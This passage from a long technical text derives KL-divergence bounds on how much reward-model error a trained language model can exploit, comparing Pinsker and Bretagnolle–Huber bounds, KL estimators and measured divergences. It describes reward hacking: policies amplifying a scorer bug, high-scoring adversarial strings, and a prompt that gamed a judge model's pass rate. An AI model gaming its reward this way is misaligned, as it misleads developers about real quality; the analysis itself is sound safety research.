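Pinsker's inequality has an obvious defect at large divergences: √(D/2) keeps growing, while the total variation distance can never exceed 1. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) notes that it is sharp only for distributions that are close together. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 1 at every finite divergence:

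TV(π, π₀) ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

The proof bounds S, the sum of √(π(y)π₀(y)) over all responses, from above and below. At each response, π(y)π₀(y) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. The smaller ones add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S² ≤ 1 − TV². S is also the average under π of exp(−½ log(π/π₀)). An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so S ≥ exp(−D/2). Together, the two bounds give the inequality e^(−D) ≤ 1 − TV².

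The exploited error is therefore at most B√(1 − e^(−D)). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), this Bretagnolle–Huber bound is smaller than the one from Pinsker's inequality only when D exceeds 1.594 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also lists a simpler, slightly weaker version by Tsybakov, which replaces the square root with 1 − ½e^(−D).

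| D in nats | Pinsker, √(D/2) | Bretagnolle–Huber | Tsybakov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.697 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| 5 | 1.581 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 2.236 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |

At 5 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality rules out only the top 0.3% of the range, and at 10 nats only about 0.002%. A tighter inequality would not help much. Suppose a set of responses has probability e^(−D) under the reference policy, and the trained policy chooses only from that set, keeping the relative probabilities within it. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then exactly D nats, and the total variation distance between them is 1 − e^(−D). If the responses in the set have error B and all others have error 0, the exploited error is B(1 − e^(−D)). Any such inequality can therefore exclude at most a fraction e^(−D) of the range,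 and Bretagnolle–Huber already excludes about half of that.

The Bretagnolle–Huber limit also has to be compared with h, the possible increase, not with the whole range. When errors start in the middle of the range, this limit stops excluding anything at 0.29 nats, sooner than Pinsker's. The next table shows the divergence at which this happens for each limit.

| Starting average error, as a fraction of the range | Square-root limit | Bretagnolle–Huber | Exact binary limit |
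|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 6.22 | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

So Bretagnolle–Huber is a real improvement only when the reference policy's errors are close to the bottom of their range. When the average error under that policy is in the middle of the range, even the exact limit gives no guarantee beyond 0.69 nats. A developer who wants a guarantee at larger divergences needs to know more about the error than its range and average.

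### Rare errors and the standard deviation

The error's standard deviation is easy to estimate and often much smaller than B/2, but it cannot replace σ, as earlier examples showed. It also becomes a smaller fraction of σ as errors become rarer. Suppose a bug in the scorer adds one point to any response that contains a certain odd phrase, and the reference policy writes the phrase once in a thousand responses. The error is 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. Its standard deviation is 0.032, while its true sub-Gaussian parameter is 0.269. Hoeffding's lemma gives σ ≤ 0.5.

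| Probability of the error after training | D in nats | Exploited error | Limit using 0.032 | Limit using 0.269 | Limit using 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0075 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.86 |

In the last row the policy always writes the phrase, so its KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and its exploited error is 0.999. The standard deviation gives a limit of 0.12, which is invalid because it is only about an eighth of that error. Hoeffding's value gives 1.86, which is correct but vacuous. The true parameter gives 0.9991, just above the exploited error. The standard deviation also fails in the other rows, though only narrowly when the probability has doubled.

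A developer who estimated the standard deviation from samples could do even worse. If they sampled 500 responses from the reference policy, there is a 61% chance that none would contain the phrase, and the estimate would then be zero.

The value 0.269 comes from the Kearns–Saul inequality. For an error that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0,

σ² = (1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p))

with σ² = ¼ at p = ½. Multiplying σ by B covers a two-valued error with range B. For the padded answer, which has p = 0.2 and B = 3, the formula gives the value of 1.40 used in the earlier example.

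Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul published the inequality in 1998. Berend and Kontorovich could not complete the proof that Kearns and Saul had sketched, and found a different one. They left open whether ψ(λ)/λ² has only one peak, at λ = 2 log((1 − p)/p). Schlemm's *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (2014) proved that it does. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) confirms that the constant is optimal, and gives a smaller constant for when the sub-Gaussian condition only has to hold for λ up to a cutoff below the peak.

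Tilting by the λ at the peak swaps the two probabilities, so an error with probability 0.001 becomes one with probability 0.999. The exploited error is then 1 − 2p, and the divergence is (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p). With this divergence, σ√(2D) also equals 1 − 2p. A policy that swaps the probabilities therefore reaches the square-root limit exactly, so no smaller σ would be valid.

Making the error rarer lowers σ very slowly. At a probability of one in a million, the standard deviation is 0.001, but σ is still 0.190. For small p, σ is close to 1/√(2 log(1/p)), which is just large enough to allow an increase of 1 at a divergence of log(1/p). When p is at least 1/2, the error is no longer a rare outcome that training could amplify, and Berend and Kontorovich prove that the standard deviation can replace σ for positive λ, and so in the limit on increases.

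Among errors with the same range and average, the two-valued error is the worst case, so the formula also applies to other bounded errors, with p as the average's position in the range on a scale from 0 to 1. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* points out that this bound improves on Hoeffding's lemma except when the average is at the midpoint. The improvement is often modest. If errors run from 0 to 10 and average 1, σ is at most 4.27, compared with 5 from Hoeffding's lemma.

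Pinsker's inequality has a matching refinement, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger. Its constant depends on the smallest probability, among those that are at least ½, that the reference distribution gives to any set of responses. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) describes this constant as the best possible for a given reference distribution. The refinement rarely helps with a language model, because when every response is improbable, some set of responses has a probability very near ½, and the refined constant is almost the same as Pinsker's. The total variation bound has to hold for every error with the given range, including one that splits the responses into two sets of nearly equal probability. The Kearns–Saul formula is smaller because it uses the average of the particular error.

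There is a correct inequality with the standard deviation in it, but it measures the distance between policies differently. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* gives it under the name Chapman–Robbins:

exploited error ≤ (standard deviation) · √χ²

where χ² is the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) over all responses, minus 1. Squaring the trained policy's probabilities makes χ² far more sensitive than D to responses that were once rare. Always writing the odd phrase gives χ² = 999, and the limit is 0.0316 · √999, or 0.999, exactly the error gained. The standard deviation is thus usable only with a distance of 999 in place of 6.9.

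### Bounded rewards in two recent proofs

Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic for most reward models, because they end in a linear layer whose output has no maximum. Recent proofs about language-model training still often assume boundedness, because Pinsker's inequality then applies.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, assume that the true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and R. Mroueh is one of the authors, and they remark that sub-Gaussian rewards could replace this assumption. They study the regret of best-of-n, meaning the amount by which its average true reward falls short of the highest true reward that any response could earn. Their bound is

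regret ≤ e(√C_U + √C_V) + 2R√(½ log(1 + (C_U − 1)/n))

Here e is the largest absolute proxy error over all responses. C_U is one over the reference policy's probability of giving a response with the highest proxy reward, and C_V is the same for the true reward.

The last term applies Pinsker's inequality to the divergence between best-of-n and a policy that always finds a response with the highest proxy reward, rather than to D. This divergence shrinks as n grows, but if the top response has a probability of one in a million, the term exceeds R, and so is vacuous, until n reaches about 1.54 million. This is partly because the proof includes a factor of 2 from a formula for rewards between −R and R. Rewards between 0 and R do not need that factor, and without it the term falls to R at about 157,000 samples. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound than either version. Best-of-n misses the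 top response with probability (1 − 1/C_U)ⁿ, so at 1.54 million samples it loses at most 21% of R.

The first term is also loose when selection always takes the highest score. If the proxy rates a response at least as highly as the truly best one, and no error exceeds e, the response's true reward is at most 2e below the best. This bound has no factor for rarity, whereas √C_U is 1,000 for a one-in-a-million response. The theorem is more informative for soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(U/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours high scores. For this method, an exponentially weighted average of the squared errors replaces the largest error, so a few large errors on improbable responses count for less.

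Boundedness has another use in soft best-of-n, because it limits the divergence itself. No score can be more than R above another, so the selection weights differ by a factor of at most exp(R/τ), and Aminian and colleagues derive

D ≤ log(n / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−R/τ)))

With 16 samples and τ = R this is 0.90 nats, about half the 1.84 nats for ordinary best-of-16.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply the same inequality to forgetting. They train models that handle images and text on five reasoning tasks in turn, and bound how much the average reward on an earlier task can change while the model learns a later one:

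change in reward ≤ B√(H · k / 2)

B is now the range of the reward on the earlier task, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and k is the average divergence per token. By the chain rule, H · k is the divergence over whole responses, so the bound is again B√(D/2), with a different D. This D measures divergence from the old policy to the new one and averages over the old policy's responses to the old task's prompts. RLHF uses the reverse direction, but the bound holds for either direction because the reward is bounded.

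Their experiments allow responses of up to 2,048 tokens. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once the average divergence reaches 2/2,048, or about 0.001 nats per token. A model that starts with 50% accuracy can lose at most 0.5, so the threshold falls to 0.00024 nats per token.

Luo and colleagues use the bound to argue that a KL penalty has to cover the old task's prompts, though they do not compute the bound during training. The usual penalty measures divergence only on the current task's prompts, and a small divergence there does not limit how far the model's answers to the old prompts have moved. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a standard reinforcement-learning method, average accuracy across the five tasks after the last one was 42.3% with the usual penalty and 44.3% without it. They instead design a penalty on changes to the model's weights, which takes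 less computation than a KL penalty covering the old prompts.

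## How far fine-tuned language models move from their starting point

Every version of the limit depends on D. If a developer knows only the range of the error, the square-root limit becomes vacuous by the time D reaches 2 nats, so it matters whether real models move by one nat or by fifty. A formula gives D for best-of-n selection, but for trained models researchers have to estimate it from samples. Many published figures labelled "KL" measure something other than D.

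### Best-of-n selection

The best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives these upper bounds:

| n | 4 | 16 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on D, in nats | 0.64 | 1.84 | 2.05 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 8.21 |

The formula can overstate D, although researchers used it for years as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the better output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so D never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The gap arises because the same output appears repeatedly among the n samples, and duplicates give best-of-n nothing more to choose from.

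Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many responses, no two share a score, and the scores vary continuously. A language model cannot meet these conditions, because each response it can write has a probability above zero. But Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats at n = 16 but 2 nats at n = 1,000. A paragraph of text usually has a probability far below one in a million, so the formula works well for long answers and badly for one-word answers.

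For short answers, the reference policy's probability of the top-scoring response gives a tighter bound on the divergence. If that probability is 1%, best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 4.61 nats, compared with 5.91 from the formula. Since nobody knows the top response in practice, Beirami and colleagues use the probability of the response selected each time and average the results. They conjecture that this average is never below the true D. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. Overestimating D makes the guarantee σ√(2D) weaker but still valid.

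Some experiments reach large divergences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They tried values of n up to 8,192, where the formula gives 8.0 nats. Small reward models selected the responses, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The researchers also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting each pool of responses exponentially by proxy reward and computing the divergence within the pool. Unlike the divergence of a trained model, this one cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which is the value when all the weight falls on one response.

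Aouad and colleagues also ask how large a divergence is useful when the reward model has learned from only M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then raise the average true reward by more than

s√(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

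Even with p = 1, this stops growing at 7.1 nats for M = 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for M = 300,000. In their experiments over that range, the best true reward over all n grew roughly with √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The thresholds in nats are probably too low for real reward models, because the calculation assumes independent rewards and real reward models can generalize from one response to similar ones.

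Aouad and colleagues set out to explain a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in experiments on an earlier generation of models. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell.

### A whole-response measurement

Amini and colleagues measured D directly for a trained model. Their reference policy was a version of GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews. They trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive review in each pair. They took 512 prompts, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, and drew 4,000 continuations of each from the trained model. For every continuation, they computed the log ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the reference.

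The average KL(π‖π₀), summed over the whole response, was 6.76 nats. This is the D in the limit. Best-of-n would need about 2,300 samples per prompt to move as far. Amini and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning with penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Some ended below 5 nats and others above.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and making reviews more positive is a simple task. Even such simple tuning can move a model well over 2 nats from its starting point, but the figure is a poor guide to the KL divergence of models that write thousands of tokens.

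### Reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models with no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point and need not be held close to it. The reward is +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. The method raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens.

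DAPO restrains each update by removing the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or lower it by more than 20%, relative to the policy that generated the current batch. But that policy changes during training, so small updates alone do not guarantee a small D. Suppose each update raises the mean of a normally distributed score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a divergence of 0.005 nats. The divergences of a hundred such updates sum to 0.5 nats, but the final mean is ten standard deviations from where it started, and the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is 50 nats.

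In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) had two trained versions of a model write solutions to AIME problems. At each token, the team compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the starting model's, given the same preceding text. After DAPO training, the distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. After SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, they were almost identical at over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, changed many more positions.

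The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, so these percentages cannot be converted into nats of KL divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. It also stays finite when the software cuts off each distribution's least likely tokens, as the team's did, whereas KL can then be infinite. But it increases very little when rare tokens become more common. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats and the KL divergence is 0.082 nats, more than twenty times as much. A position with a Jensen–Shannon divergence near zero can therefore still add to D.

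Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured the KL divergence between trained and base models in both directions. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, then averaged the divergence at each token position over responses to 500 test problems. It peaked in the first two tokens and was small afterwards. Training raised Olmo's probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's probability of opening with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58.

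These probabilities give a lower bound on D, because looking only at a response's opening cannot increase the divergence. The binary divergence kl(0.65, 0.14) is 0.68 nats, and kl(0.58, 0.04) is 1.20 nats. The full value of D in each case is higher by whatever the rest of the response adds.

Accuracy depends heavily on how a response opens. When Wang and colleagues had the untrained Olmo model continue openings written by the trained one, it solved 78% of the problems, slightly more than the trained model's 75%. When the trained model continued the untrained model's openings, it solved only 44%. Forcing the "Okay" opening raised the untrained model's accuracy from 42% to 78% with no training. Forcing an opening is itself a policy, and its divergence from the untrained model is the average of log(1/q), where q is the opening's original probability. At q = 0.14 that is about 2 nats, so in this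 case a large improvement in the true reward needs only a small move from the untrained model.

A policy that always answers correctly can be close to the starting model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the nearest policy that always solves it is log(1/p) nats away, which is 0.69 nats for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest always-correct policy available to it.

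Actual training runs also change things that correctness does not require, such as response length. In the test with swapped openings, the trained Olmo model's responses averaged about 9,400 tokens, against 4,600 for the original model. Tiny differences per token add up over responses that long. In a hypothetical 4,000-token response, D would be 40 nats if every token contributed 0.01 nats. It would also be 40 nats if 2% of the tokens contributed 0.5 nats each and the rest nothing, so D can be large even when a model changed at few positions.

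| Policy | Responses | What the figure measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8,192, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Answers to general user prompts | KL(π‖π₀), whole response, upper bound | 8.0 nats |
| GPT-2 after DPO | Film reviews from prompts of 2–8 tokens | KL(π‖π₀), whole response | 6.76 nats |
| Olmo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | Mathematics, thousands of tokens | KL(π‖π₀), lower bound from the opening | 0.68 nats |
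| Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning | Mathematics | KL(π‖π₀), lower bound from the opening | 1.20 nats |
| Qwen2.5-32B after DAPO | Mathematics, up to 20,480 tokens in training | Jensen–Shannon, per token | Near zero at over 83% of positions |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SimpleRL | Mathematics | Jensen–Shannon, per token | Near zero at over 98% of positions |

### Per-token averages

By the chain rule, D is a sum over tokens, but the "KL" in papers and training logs is often an average per token. One common version of the formula for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method on which DAPO builds, divides the KL penalty by the number of tokens. With 4,000-token responses, the logged value could be 0.01 when D is 40.

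*Features as Rewards* (2026) averages KL over only certain tokens to find where a trained model differs from its base model. For each response, it takes one average of the per-token divergence over names and other entities that the evidence supports, and another over those it does not support. It uses KL(π₀‖π) on text from the base model and KL(π‖π₀) on text from the trained model. These averages are suited to comparing kinds of token, but none of them can serve as D.

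Multiplying a per-token average by the average length does not reliably give D. Suppose half of a model's responses have 100 tokens and average 0.1 nats per token, and the other half have 1,900 tokens and average 0.01. The totals are 10 and 19 nats, so D is 14.5. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives 0.055 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 1,000 gives 55. A developer who wants D should sum the per-token values within each response, then average the totals across responses.

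### Estimating D from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so all estimates of D use samples from the trained policy. The simplest estimator, called K1, averages the log ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those samples. It is correct on average, but it can be negative when there are few samples.

K3, an alternative that John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a correction. With r = π₀(y)/π(y), it averages

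r − 1 − log r

K3 is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1. Its average is also correct in theory, because r averages 1 over samples from π as long as π can produce every response that π₀ can. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that many developers prefer K3 because its estimates usually vary less.

For whole responses, K3 can behave much worse. On the film-review model, with one sample per estimate, Amini and colleagues obtained 6.76 ± 0.16 from K1 and 6.28 ± 2.54 from K3 (mean ± standard deviation). The gap of 0.48 means that r averaged 0.52 in the samples when it should have averaged 1. They attribute this bias to numerical instability. K3's wide spread comes from reviews, often negative ones, that the reference model generates fairly often and the trained model almost never does. Such a review has an enormous r, so a single one in the sample can dominate the estimate.

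Their own estimator computes the full KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text, instead of using only the sampled token. It gave 6.76 ± 0.11. It can never be negative, and it adds little computation because the models already produce those distributions. With ten samples per estimate, its standard deviation fell to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for K1 and 0.79 for K3.

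An estimator that gives the right value for the KL divergence can still make a poor penalty. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's weights reduce the penalty most. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes a popular shortcut that computes a gradient for each token's divergence and adds them up. The shortcut treats the text before each token as fixed, so it ignores how changing an early token changes what the model writes later.

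*A Comedy of Estimators* examines how the choice and placement of the KL estimator affect a model training on its own fresh samples. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting K1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty does not keep the model near π₀, and training was unstable. With K3 in the reward, the gradient is wrong and training collapsed. K3 in the loss, which is GRPO's usual arrangement, trained stably, but its gradient is that of the next-token divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π), with the preceding text held fixed, rather than that of D. The use of a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence about a run's final D, which has to be measured separately.

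### The wrong direction

KL(π₀‖π) averages the log-probability ratio log(π₀/π) over the reference policy's responses. For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds it by n − 1 − log n. At n = 16 this bound is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for D.

The more dangerous discrepancy is when KL(π₀‖π) is small and D is large. Suppose a trained model behaves exactly like the reference half the time, and the other half it gives one fixed response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Suppose also that the reference policy gives that response with probability e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. KL(π₀‖π) is then at most 0.69 nats, because no response has lost more than half its probability. D is 9.3 nats, but a developer who looked only at KL(π₀‖π) would conclude that the model had hardly moved.

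Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(π₀‖π) to predict how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Models that diverged more on the new task forgot more, and a quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did. In a small image-classification experiment, KL(π₀‖π) predicted forgetting slightly better than D did, accounting for 96% of the variation against 93%. This is good evidence about forgetting, but these divergences help with exploited error only if the error is bounded or its tails under the trained policy are known.

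Papers differ on which direction of KL they call "forward". Shenfeld and colleagues use the term for KL(π₀‖π), while Wang and colleagues use it for KL(π‖π₀). Readers can reliably tell which direction a paper means by checking which model wrote the responses in the average. For D, it must be the trained model.

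## What the limit guarantees at those distances

The table gives the largest exploited error that the limit allows at each of six distances, in multiples of the error's sub-Gaussian parameter σ and of its range B.

| D in nats | A policy at about this distance | Limit from σ, σ√(2D) | Limit from the range, B√(D/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Half as far as best-of-2 | 0.45σ | 0.22B |
| 0.5 | Between best-of-3 and best-of-4 | 1.00σ | 0.50B |
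| 2 | Best-of-19 | 2.00σ | 1.00B |
| 6.76 | GPT-2 tuned to write positive film reviews | 3.68σ | 1.84B |
| 13.35 | Llama 2-chat with a very rare string in 1% of responses | 5.17σ | 2.58B |
| 40 | 4,000-token responses at 0.01 nats per token | 8.94σ | 4.47B |

The range column is vacuous from 2 nats on, so a developer who knows only B should subtract B from the proxy gain. The σ column stays useful for longer. Between 6.76 and 40 nats, the limit grows only 2.4 times while the divergence grows sixfold.

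The policy at 13.35 nats comes from Kwa and colleagues, who ran an automated search for token strings that a reward model scores highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A policy that outputs this string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama 2-chat, is 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, but its average reward is less than 0.03 points higher. A large D therefore means only that the exploited error could be large.

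The square-root limit guarantees that the exploited error stays below a fraction f of the range only if D ≤ 2f². For a tenth of the range, the divergence can be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.000005 nats per token over 4,000 tokens. Even best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n selection, has a divergence of 0.19 nats.

A policy at a greater distance also doesn't necessarily exploit more error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs, where the true reward is always 0 and the proxy wrongly gives the second output 1 point. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the policy 0.280 nats and lowers the average error by 0.18. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats but raises the average error by 0.07, close to the limit of 0.08 at that distance.

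### When the true gain must be positive

The guaranteed true gain, which is the proxy gain minus σ√(2D), is positive when

(proxy gain) / √(2D) > σ

A developer can measure everything on the left side. For example, a proxy reward gain of 3 points at 6.76 nats makes the left side 0.82, so the true reward must have risen if σ is below 0.82.

The square-root limit applies to the proxy reward U as well as to its error. If U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_U, the ratio on the left side cannot exceed σ_U, so the guarantee can be positive only if σ is smaller than σ_U. Similarly, if U has range B_U, the proxy gain is at most B_U√(D/2), so subtracting B√(D/2) can leave a positive value only if B is smaller than B_U.

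In the common case where a developer knows only that the true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, B is 2, twice B_U, and the guarantee is not positive at any distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a production system in which a prompt change raised the pass rate that a judge model gave to explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before. A change of that size in the pass rate needs at least 0.72 nats. The range limit at 0.72 nats is 1.20, about twice the proxy gain of 0.57, so it would not have certified this false improvement or a real one of the same size.

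A narrow error range gives a much more useful guarantee. If a scorer marks out of 10 and is never more than 1 point off in either direction, B is 2. If the proxy score rises by 5 points, the true score must then rise by at least 3, however far the policy has moved.

Accuracy on preference data does not show that σ is small. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A reward model that fits this data perfectly would still do so if it added M points to every helpful answer and subtracted M from every refusal, however large M is. If the reference policy refuses half the time, these offsets alone give the error a σ of M.

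### Independent normal errors

In the earlier case where V and X are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2. At 6.76 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward raises it by √2 · 3.68, or 5.20 points.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how this gain divides. When V and X are independent and normal, the true share of any proxy gain is

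Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here that fraction is one half, so the true reward rises by 2.60 and the exploited error is also 2.60. The limit allows an exploited error of up to 3.68, so it guarantees a true gain of only 1.52.

The next table varies the size of the error, with D still at 6.76 nats and the standard deviation of V at 1.

| Standard deviation of X | Proxy gain | True gain | Limit on exploited error | Guaranteed true gain |
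|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.11 | 3.29 | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 2.60 | 3.68 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 8.22 | 1.64 | 7.35 | 0.87 |

The noisiest proxy has the largest proxy gain but the smallest true gain. In this independent normal case, the guaranteed gain is always more than half the true gain if the policy achieves the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence. With equal standard deviations, a run that achieves less than 71% of that largest proxy gain is not guaranteed any true gain.

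Averaging several reward models can reduce σ. If four models have independent normal errors of equal size, their average has half the σ of one model, which moves the example from the second row of the table to the first. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for bounded rewards. If each model's errors average to zero across training runs, the gap in true reward between training on the mean of n models and training on V itself shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The result does not cover biases that all the models share, which averaging cannot remove.

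Real rewards are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted scores from their 70-billion-parameter reward model for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer lower tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

The limit itself does not assume that V and X are independent. But dependence affects how much the proxy reward can rise at a given distance, and so whether anything remains after subtracting σ√(2D). Suppose V and X are jointly normal with correlation ρ. For the policy that is best for the proxy, the guarantee is positive only if

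ρ > −σ_V / (2σ)

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V. The true gain itself is positive as long as ρ > −σ_V/σ. In between, the true reward rises and the limit cannot show it. The next table uses 6.76 nats and σ_V = 1 again.

| σ | Correlation ρ | Proxy gain | True gain | Limit on exploited error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 3.68 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 2.60 | 1.30 | 3.68 | −1.08 |
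| 2 | −0.8 | 4.93 | −1.64 | 7.35 | −2.42 |

In the last row the responses that the proxy overrates most are mostly bad ones, and training against the proxy makes the model worse.

A negative correlation between the error and the true reward can also be harmless. Suppose the proxy U is half the true reward V, so it ranks responses perfectly but halves the differences between them. The error is then −V/2, and its correlation with V is −1. The guarantee is zero, even though every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true reward. Doubling the proxy's scores would remove the error entirely. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy rewards before comparing them with the true reward, and anyone computing a guarantee also has to choose a scale.

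The natural scale need not give the best guarantee. In the example with two independent standard normals, doubling U raises the proxy gain to 10.40 and changes the error to 2U − V, with σ = √5. The guarantee rises from 1.52 to 2.18. For a less efficient run, with 80% of the best proxy gain, doubling U lowers the guarantee from 0.48 to 0.10.

### Unlimited true gains from an imperfect proxy

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues appears much more favorable than the square-root limit. It assumes that V and X are independent and light-tailed, that V has no maximum, and that the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as the KL penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

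The optimal policy's weighting factor, exp(U/β), is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the first factor reweights V as if there were no error. Lowering β therefore keeps raising both V and X.

With two independent standard normals, the true reward and the average error each rise by 1/β. At β = 0.1, each has risen by 10, so the proxy reward has risen by 20, and D is 100 nats. The square-root limit allows an exploited error of up to 14.1, so it guarantees a true gain of at least 5.9. The limit is looser than the actual error of 10 because it must also cover policies that select for X alone, whereas Theorem 4 covers only the optimal policy for U with an error unrelated to V. Both results allow the exploited error to grow without bound.

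Kwa and colleagues say that the theorem needs the error to be independent of the true reward, which they think real reward models violate. Without independence, optimizing the proxy can fail even if the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward V is a standard normal variable. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extreme values of the proxy reward U then come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1. As the threshold on U rises, the average of V among responses above it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a response with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass. Their conclusion still holds, since the proxy reward grows without limit while the average true reward never exceeds 1.

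Experiments also show true reward falling under optimization. Gao and colleagues trained small proxy reward models to imitate a larger one with 6 billion parameters, which stood in for the true reward, and then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies. For best-of-n, with d = √D, the gain in true reward followed

d(a − b·d)

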